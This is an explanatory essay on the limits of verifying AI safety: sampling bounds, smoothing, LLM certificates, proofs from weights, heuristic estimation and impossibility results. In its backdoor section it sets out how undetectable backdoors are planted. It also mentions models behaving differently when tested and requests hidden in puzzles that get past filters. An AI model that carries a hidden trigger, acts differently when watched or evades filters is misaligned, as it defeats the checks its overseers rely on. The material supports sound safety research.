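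The number of trials needed to estimate a success rate doesn't depend on the size of the network, so sampling is a very good way to measure ordinary success rates. With 1,000 tasks, one can measure a rate near 50% to within about three percentage points. Sampling works much less well for rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

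The bound also assumes that future inputs come from the distribution the tester sampled. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. A model states its confidence in each answer, and a threshold determines whether to use the answer or pass the question on. The researchers chose thresholds on school science questions, aiming for at most 20% errors, and then applied them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the answers that passed the threshold, 30.8% were wrong for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even without a change of dataset, the Clopper–Pearson method could certify an error rate of at most 20% for only three combinations of model and dataset, and could not certify 10% for any.

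An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. If a model has a hidden three-token trigger, a test on three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it, but someone who knows the trigger can cause the failure every time.

Sampling also fails if the model behaves differently when tested. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the nonprofit research group Alignment Research Center, gives this problem as a reason to study a model's internals. A highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", situations set up to tempt it into misbehaving.

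Finally, someone has to decide which answers count as failures. If a second model does the judging and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, three million harmless answers will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and a real failure rate of one in a million will disappear among them. Known error rates allow a correction. If this judge also misses a tenth of real failures and flags a share q of all answers, the true failure rate is

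p = (q − 0.001)/0.899.

But the error rates have to come from answers that people have labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops statistical tests for language models with imperfect judges, warns that its certificates hold only relative to the labelled data and inherit any bias in it.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can give a guarantee against an attacker if the attacker may change the input only slightly and the developer is willing to change the classifier. The method is called randomized smoothing. For a network f and an input x, it works like this:

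1. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on every copy and return the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, g.
3. From the counts, compute a lower limit p on the chance that f gives this label to a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, g gives the same label to every input within distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of x.

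Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. The formula comes from the worst possible f. Moving x a small distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. For a given p, the label loses votes fastest if f assigns it to everything on one side of a flat boundary and to nothing on the other. That boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and the label keeps its majority until x reaches it.

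With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies that all get the same label, the rule above gives p ≥ 0.997 at 95% confidence and a radius of 0.69. The radius is a straight-line distance, so for a small image with 3,072 colour values it allows a change of about 3/255 to every value, or a larger change to a few of them. Using 100,000 copies would increase the radius only to 1.00.

The method needs no bounds on the network's internal values, so it can handle networks far too large for the verifiers in the previous section. But every answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to g instead of f. Stronger noise gives a larger radius but hides details that the classifier needs.

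A version for text hides tokens instead of adding noise. Suppose a filter classifies a 100-token prompt by majority vote, basing each of many votes on five randomly chosen tokens. An attacker who replaces five tokens can affect only the votes based on at least one of them, about 23% of the total. If 80% of the votes were for "harmful", at least 57% still are, whatever the new tokens are. But a filter that reads only a twentieth of the prompt at a time will miss any harm that depends on how the parts fit together.

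### Certificates for language models

Smoothing protects one input at a time, while another group of certificates bounds a rate over many prompts. A typical specification, from *Lumos* (2025), is that a model's answer is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. The certifier draws prompts independently, counts the safe answers and computes a confidence interval, for which earlier certifiers used the Clopper–Pearson method. By the 3/n rule, supporting the 0.99 figure takes about 300 prompts with no unsafe answers.

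Isha Chaudhary and colleagues developed certificates of this kind in 2024 for bias and for how well models comprehend stated knowledge, in work known as QuaCer and LLMCert. Others have since applied the idea to conversations of several turns and to how agents select tools. All these certificates guarantee a rate over a stated distribution at a stated confidence. Their advantage over an ordinary benchmark is that the distribution can contain far more prompts than anyone could run, and the bound covers all of them on average. But a distribution built from known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, does not cover jailbreaks invented later.

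Drawing one answer per prompt also reveals little about the other answers the model might give. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds, free of sampling error, on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt passes an automatic check. Its program builds a tree of partial answers and always extends the most probable one.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Say it gives token A a probability of 0.6, token B 0.3 and all the others together 0.1. The probability of an acceptable answer could still be anything from 0 to 1.
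2. Extend A. The model ends the answer there with probability 0.9, so the complete answer "A" has probability 0.54. The check accepts it, and the lower bound rises to 0.54.
3. Extend B, which is now the most probable unfinished answer. The model ends it with probability 0.8, so the complete answer "B" has probability 0.24. The check rejects it, and the upper bound falls to 0.76.

After three runs of the model, the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.54 and 0.76. The 0.22 gap is the total probability of the unfinished answers. A tester who requires at least 0.9 can stop here, because the prompt has already failed. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that extends one partial answer per run can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

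The BEAVER paper tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. A prompt counted as risky if the model's probability of giving an acceptable answer was below 0.9. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, while a verifier that drew random answers certified 34 with more than four times as many runs of the model. Random sampling wastes computation because it generates a full answer each time, and a repeated answer adds no information. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

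The prompts came from a distribution that pairs ordinary requests with adversarial instructions, so the Clopper–Pearson method could turn the counts into rates. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, at least 27% are risky for each model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. These are lower bounds on how often a model can be made to do something bad, and the true shares may be higher because prompts that BEAVER could not settle count as not risky. Certificates of safety were much rarer, and Llama-3.3-70B received only one on toxicity.

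Wadhwa and colleagues also checked reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One experiment included only cases in which the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer was still certified risky in 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for another, so checking only the reasoning would have missed these risks.

BEAVER's proofs cover answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. If every token of the most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, that answer has a probability of about 3% after 32 tokens and about 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000. Nearly all the probability then lies in answers that are each too unlikely to be worth extending, so the lower and upper bounds stay close to 0 and 1. BEAVER also needs the model's exact token probabilities, which outsiders can get only for models with open weights. Its automatic checks include a toxicity classifier,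 and like any labeller, the classifier can mislabel whether an answer is harmful.

### Proving a success rate from the weights

Running a model on every input proves its success rate exactly, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works makes a shorter proof possible. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

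The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention layer with a single head and no other layers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Sequences of four numbers were the longest for which checking every case was still feasible.

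A proof in this work combines a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number with a theorem that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The record of running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Possible programs range from one that always returns 0, which gives a valid but useless bound with no computation, to one that tries all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation.

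The networks use a simple algorithm. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the layer then copies the number with the most weight to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 30 gets about 77% of the weight when compared with 29 and more than 99% when compared with 25. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

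The first shortcut uses only part of this account. In the input (10, 50, 20, 30), for example, the largest number is 50, and the last number, 30, also matters because the model makes its prediction from that position. Replacing the other two with two 10s or two 20s gives simpler inputs with only three different numbers. Attention computes a weighted average, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, in every order, it is right on the original. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four, and reusing intermediate results reduces the work further. This method proves an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations.

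Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by assuming the worst case for each part of the network separately. This loses a lot of precision, as it does in interval arithmetic. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = −y and g = y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1, but minimising f and g separately gives −10.1. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of g over z, which is y, into the first part. The two parts are then 0 and z, and their separate minima add up to −0.1. This works when one variable accounts for most of the variation, and knowing where that is true requires understanding the network.

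| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the bypass path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplify both further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |
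| Simplify both with a standard error bound | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 methods. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and needed a fuller explanation of the network. An accurate explanation also helped when the length of the proof stayed the same. Proofs that assumed the attention scores depend only on the size of the number being attended to gave tighter bounds for networks where this was closer to true. The strength of a proof can therefore be used to test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method this way.

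The savings would matter more for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, but the work for the 95.3% method grows only with the square of the input's length, so it increases roughly sixfold. Gross and colleagues checked their approach on 604 other networks with different input lengths.

These proofs are an inefficient way to learn a failure rate, though. The 95.3% proof shows that the model fails on at most 4.7% of inputs, while the true figure is 0.08%. Sixty-four random trials without a failure would give the same 4.7% bound at 95% confidence. Unlike the trials, the proof has no 5% chance of error, and it doesn't depend on whether the model behaves differently in tests. These advantages matter little for a small network on a made-up task. They would matter a great deal for a frontier model, but nobody understands how one works fully enough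 to write such a proof.

More interpretability work may not remove another obstacle. In these networks, the attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. Each is close to a simple matrix, with a small remainder that looks like noise. The remainders mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine unless it shows why they don't combine that way. For example, 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to a total of about 100 in size, but they could add up to 10,000. Simplifying all four matrices separately made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proved accuracy useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow of why such errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, the accuracy we can prove for a large network could stay near zero even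 if we understood everything meaningful in it.

*Evaluating Explanations* cites two follow-ups to this work, from 2024 and 2025. The certified findings about GPT-2's attention heads apply interpretability to a much larger network, but they cover small regions around single prompts and don't establish a success rate. Gross and colleagues suggest that progress on the noise may require reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case.

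### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, now mainly researches typical-case arguments. A heuristic argument resembles a proof but may fill a gap with a plausible assumption. The most important is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 small errors, this presumption gives the typical total of 100 instead of the worst case.

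The main purpose is to estimate the probability of rare and catastrophic outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. A developer could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if no catastrophic output ever appeared in training.

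The Center wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not managed to define formally. Such estimates never rely on the assumption that a network's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. Suppose a function has 2³⁰ possible inputs, a rough argument puts its average output at 0, and it returns 1 on the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2³⁰, or about one ten-millionth, because there is no explanation yet for why the other inputs should also give 1. This is a strange answer if the function does always return 1, but the Center responds that a short explanation of that fact should then exist, and that an estimator given the explanation can produce the right answer.

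The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an estimator do as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output, and the estimator must match that in about the same time. (To keep the explanation from just containing the answer, the estimator must work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.) A stronger version of the conjecture is that a program could build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. The Center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

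### How the estimates perform

Early experiments used small language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compared two approaches. One, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. If only prompts with a certain one-in-a-million word can trigger an output, for example, a tester can put that word in half the prompts and divide the resulting rate by 500,000. The other approach fits a distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolates to rare cases without finding an input that causes one. Importance sampling was more accurate. On two of the models, its two versions had average losses between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the better extrapolation method and 6.5 and 6.9 for a constant guess. (Lower is better.)

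According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, the most dangerous mistake for a safety test. Extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high because it treats internal values as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The newer method splits a rare event into levels. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be the product of nine conditional probabilities of 0.1, each easy to measure.

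The Center has since turned to simpler networks in which it can prove how good an estimator is. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made of ordinary layers with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. It estimates the average output without running the network on any inputs. For one ReLU whose input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the program carries a description of the distribution from layer to layer in the form of cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and further numbers that measure how far the distribution is from normal. The estimate is approximate because the program drops cumulants above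 a chosen order.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers of width n, their best method reaches a small target error about n times faster than sampling, on average over the random weights. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method with ReLUs. At width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four.

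The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value in a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. By the 3/n rule, that many samples without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,900. The estimator's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimators that are competitive with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

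Depth is the main difficulty. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of Wu and colleagues' method did worse than sampling. The Center then offered prizes for better estimators and strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. The first phase used random networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One participant's summary, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that a 46-fold advantage at four layers shrank to 1.3-fold at 32 and became unstable. That summary covers only published methods, and the leading teams had published nothing. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like Wu and colleagues' a better chance.

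Trained networks are even harder. The Center calls them challenging "even for tiny models", because training gives the weights a structure that the assumptions for random weights don't account for. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network using their estimates in place of samples, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method. The current evidence supports the matching sampling principle for wide, shallow, random networks, whereas language models are deep and trained, and their inputs don't follow a normal distribution.

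### Is an estimate that can change a guarantee?

An obvious objection is that nobody should rely on a safety figure that a new argument could overturn. The detector with three conditions shows how large the revision could be. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and a catastrophe requires all three, so without further assumptions one can prove only that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million. Assuming the conditions are independent lowers the estimate to 10⁻¹⁸. But if a common cause, such as a model pursuing a harmful aim, makes them always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

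*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which an Alignment Research Center researcher gives his own views, concedes that a heuristic estimator could perform terribly and that individual arguments may be wrong. He replies that when an argument fails, someone can express the reason as a further argument, which the estimator can take into account. On this view, proof is too strict a standard, because a network can behave well without there being a short proof that it does, and sampling is too weak, because it relies on the network behaving the same way on untested inputs.

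This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't make any particular estimate safe to rely on, because a user today cannot tell whether the estimate omits an important argument that nobody has found yet. The Center gives an example from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would show. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an explanation of its behaviour could exist without anyone being able to find it in the weights. The Center therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, but this cannot help someone who has only the finished weights.

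Changed inputs remain a problem too. No analysis of a model can reveal how often people will ask for help with homework, so the Center would learn the distribution of inputs from samples. It considers this acceptable because training may have shaped a model to look good to its evaluators, while nobody has shaped the world's requests that way. (Attackers do shape their requests, of course, and an estimate for ordinary use doesn't cover them.)

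Much therefore depends on whether anyone can find the explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes the hope that gradient descent could find them, much as it finds a language model's weights, if someone can write down the right objective. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the Center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. It says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

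## What do the impossibility results rule out?

Loose bounds and missing explanations are shortcomings of particular methods, and better methods may remove them. Several theorems apply to every possible method, but each covers only certain systems, or verifiers with certain kinds of access. People often cite these theorems as reasons why nobody could ever verify an advanced AI system, but a theorem applies to a real model only if its conditions hold.

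### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property, such as "never prints the word *attack*", for all programs. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program outputs and not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints *attack*. We could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints *attack*. The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so the checker would do what Turing proved impossible. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial behavioural property.

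The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right yes or no for every program. It allows a sound checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and it allows a proof about one particular program. It also doesn't apply to a restricted class of programs such as ReLU networks without loops, which always stop after a fixed number of steps. Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle any statement about such networks that uses only linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", with variables ranging over the real numbers. The proof replaces each ReLU with input z and output y by the formula

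(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The remaining statement is in linear real arithmetic, which has a decision procedure. The procedure handles even statements that alternate "for every" and "there is", such as the absence of a hidden trigger, as long as linear inequalities can describe the possible triggers.

Rice's theorem matters more for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because that code can be an arbitrary program. The operator can still refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of the required property, though this will also block some harmless programs.

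### How a Boolean formula becomes a network

A decidable question can still take far too long to settle. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly (in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size). An NP-complete problem is one in NP that is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly. In 2017, Katz and colleagues turned Boolean formulas into ReLU networks to argue that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete.

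The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses this idea. Take the formula

(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B).

Each of the four assignments of true and false violates one clause, so the formula can never be true. To encode it, let the inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has one ReLU per clause, which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false:

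ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a − b), ReLU(a + b − 1).

The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if all four are 0. That isn't enough, because a = b = ½ also makes them all 0. The second output therefore adds up

½ − ReLU(½ − a) − ReLU(a − ½)

and the same expression for b. Each is 0 if its input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. The formula can be true if and only if some allowed input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that proves there is no such input has proved that the formula is never true.

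Ladner and colleagues describe 100 such networks, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built from random formulas with three variables per clause. Half of the formulas can be made true and half cannot. Manino knew which in advance, so the benchmark can be used to catch a verifier that gives wrong answers. The largest formulas have 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, so the networks have at most 700 ReLUs.

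In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired two gaps in the original proof. First, Katz and colleagues had meant one part of their network to reject inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1, but it accepts every value in between. Setting every input to ½ would then make every three-variable clause count as true, so every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues also fixed this in a later version. Second, to show membership in NP, they proposed guessing a counterexample and checking it by running the network, but they never showed that if a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly.

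For any fixed number of ReLUs, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. If the number of ReLUs can grow, Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Making a network shallow or storing its weights very coarsely therefore does not guarantee easy proofs.

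If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every network, so a verifier's good record on one family of networks is weak evidence about how it will do on another. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Verifiers now handle the collision-avoidance networks easily, for example. Solvers for Boolean formulas have the same worst-case limit, and chip designers rely on them every day.

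### Loops and unlimited memory

Recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier values back in, can be harder still to verify. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network with rational weights can imitate any computer program if it stores its values with unlimited precision. The network keeps its memory in the digits of a number. If the number is 0.27, dividing it by 10 and adding 0.5 gives 0.527, which stores a 5 in front of the older digits. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 5 removes the 5. Two such numbers provide as much memory as any program needs. Deciding whether the network ever produces a certain output is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program stops, which no algorithm can do in every case.

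Similar results hold for some idealised transformers. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinković, 2021) proves that a transformer with unlimited precision can imitate any program if it can write any number of intermediate steps. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) considers transformers that read a text once and accept or reject it. It proves that, in a common idealisation, no algorithm can always tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text.

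The impossibility results depend heavily on how the transformer is idealised. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that transformers whose attention picks out a single position recognise exactly the star-free languages, a fairly simple class of text patterns. Algorithms can decide whether any text matches such a pattern.

Real models have finite precision and a maximum text length, and either limit removes the undecidability. A recurrent network that keeps 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ internal states, so in principle a program could examine them all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that fixed-width arithmetic makes the question they studied decidable, though deciding it can still take exponential time or longer. A maximum length leaves only finitely many texts to try. Undecidability is therefore not an obstacle to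 verifying a real language model. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required, since 2³²⁰⁰⁰ is a number with 9,633 digits.

### A verifier that can only ask questions

Agarwal and colleagues state that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may need a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to try.

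Suppose a verifier tries every prompt except one, gets an acceptable answer each time, and reports the model as proved safe. Another model could give the same answers to those prompts and a forbidden answer to the remaining one. The verifier would wrongly report that model as safe too, so a sound verifier has to try every prompt. Choosing prompts at random doesn't help much, since a verifier that tries half of them misses a single bad prompt half the time.

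This lower bound applies to testers who can use a model only through a chat window or a programming interface. They can estimate a failure rate but cannot prove that no prompt makes the model fail. The bound doesn't apply to a verifier with access to the weights, because it can use the network's structure, as Dijkstra recommended.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a two-step method for recovering a simpler structure, a weighted automaton, from the transformer. A weighted automaton is a model of text with a fixed number of states and a table of weights for each token. To score a text, it starts with a list of numbers, one per state, and multiplies this list by each token's table in turn. Researchers have long had algorithms for comparing automata and combining them with text patterns, so a verifier could analyze all texts of a given form without listing them.

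1. Rewrite a transformer with one attention layer as a recurrent network. A program can compute attention's weighted average one token at a time by updating the average and the total weight.
2. Build a large table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the network's output on the combined text. If the rows are all combinations of a few basic rows, a small automaton reproduces the network exactly up to that length. If they nearly are, it comes close.

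The first step has a complication. The attention weights depend on the last token, which a network reading from the left hasn't seen yet. In a single layer without position information, it could keep a separate average for each possible last token, but in a deeper transformer the weights depend on the whole text. (The published formula also divides by the total weight twice, which is easy to repair.)

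The number of possible texts is a problem again in the second step. For beginnings and endings of at most two GPT-2 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with length and has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

The paper also gives a test for closed models, which uses sampled texts to check whether a model's distribution is close to that of a known automaton. For texts of up to ten tokens, the formula requires about 10⁴⁵ samples. A model that passed could still fail in rare cases. If the total difference in probability is at most 0.01, for example, the model could give harmful texts a probability of 0.5% where the automaton gives them none. The research direction is reasonable, but the method doesn't yet avoid the exponential complexity that motivates it.

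### Backdoors that nobody can find

Access to the weights is not always enough either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a contractor hired to train a company's classifier can plant a backdoor that the company has no feasible way to detect.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, which computers use to confirm that a software update came from its maker. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

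1. The contractor trains an ordinary classifier.
2. The contractor adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some pixel values, as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.
4. With the secret key, the contractor can make a tiny change to any image so that it carries a valid signature.

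A tester who only queries the classifier would have to forge a signature to notice anything. The proof therefore depends only on the existence of secure signatures, which much of the internet's security also depends on. But someone who inspects the weights may notice the extra component.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower kind of learning. In the main example, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The contractor draws the random weights from a rigged distribution that looks normal, but along one secret direction the weights cluster in thin, evenly spaced bands. Anyone who could detect this without knowing the direction could also solve a version of learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve and already use as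 a basis for encryption.

A sound verifier that is feasible to run must fail to prove robustness for nearly all honestly trained networks of the same kind as the rigged one, even those that are robust. It can never prove the rigged network robust, because that network isn't. If it often proved honestly trained networks robust, its verdicts would distinguish them from the rigged one, and by the theorem no feasible program can do that.

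Neither construction shows that someone could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model with published weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to deep networks, but it assumes even the honest developer scrambles the network so that nobody can understand its code, and a buyer could refuse scrambled networks. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that even a defender who has the weights cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, though the unusual circuit might arouse suspicion.

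Some defences remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and her colleagues pointed out that randomized smoothing can help, because its noise destroys a signature hidden in the last digits of the pixels. Further training is less dependable, because they showed how to build a backdoor that survives it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the right answer instead. If the correct function f is linear, with f(0) = 0, then

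f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. A user who suspects that x is a trigger can pick r at random and query the model at x + r and r, neither of which is likely to be a trigger. But this requires knowing that the right answers have such a simple form, and nobody knows a comparable formula for the right answers to questions in English.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt from making an AI system disregard its rules. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove all mathematical truths.

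*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) asserts that for any checker of statements about the prompts a policy forbids, there is a true statement that the checker can never confirm. Such a checker accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The proof of this result follows a 1974 argument by Gregory Chaitin and uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number of bits.

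1. There are only finitely many algorithms of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some x needs an algorithm longer than n bits, it outputs that x.
3. This program is short. If n is a million, writing n takes only 20 bits, and the rest of the program is the same for every n.
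4. If the program ever found such a proof, it would output x itself while being shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement it had just proved. So no such proof exists, although the statement is true for many prompts.

This is a sound argument about how far one can compress a prompt, but it doesn't establish that a harmful prompt gets past the guardrails. Vassilev goes directly from the theorem to the conclusion that some adversarial prompts evade any policy, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A policy that blocks everything is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it and no prompt gets through. A less extreme counterexample is a system that can only return one of 100 answers that its operator has approved.

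The version of the theorem for real systems, which have a maximum prompt length, has a further problem. In one of the two cases Vassilev considers, short algorithms can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for all of these prompts. The checker correctly fails to confirm it, and the paper counts this as satisfying the theorem. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm, and this case doesn't provide one.

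*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves something closer to what NIST announced. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can put a request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The result assumes the filter has less computing power than the model, and it is proved for some models, not all.

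NIST concludes that developers should treat security as ongoing work. It recommends that "red teams" constantly search for new attacks, and that developers regularly update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, but the support for it comes from experience. Vassilev lists attacks that use poetry, role play, pictures made of text characters and gradual escalation over a conversation, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. The theorem adds very little to this evidence, and it gives no reason to abandon proofs of narrower properties.

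### Systems designed for proof

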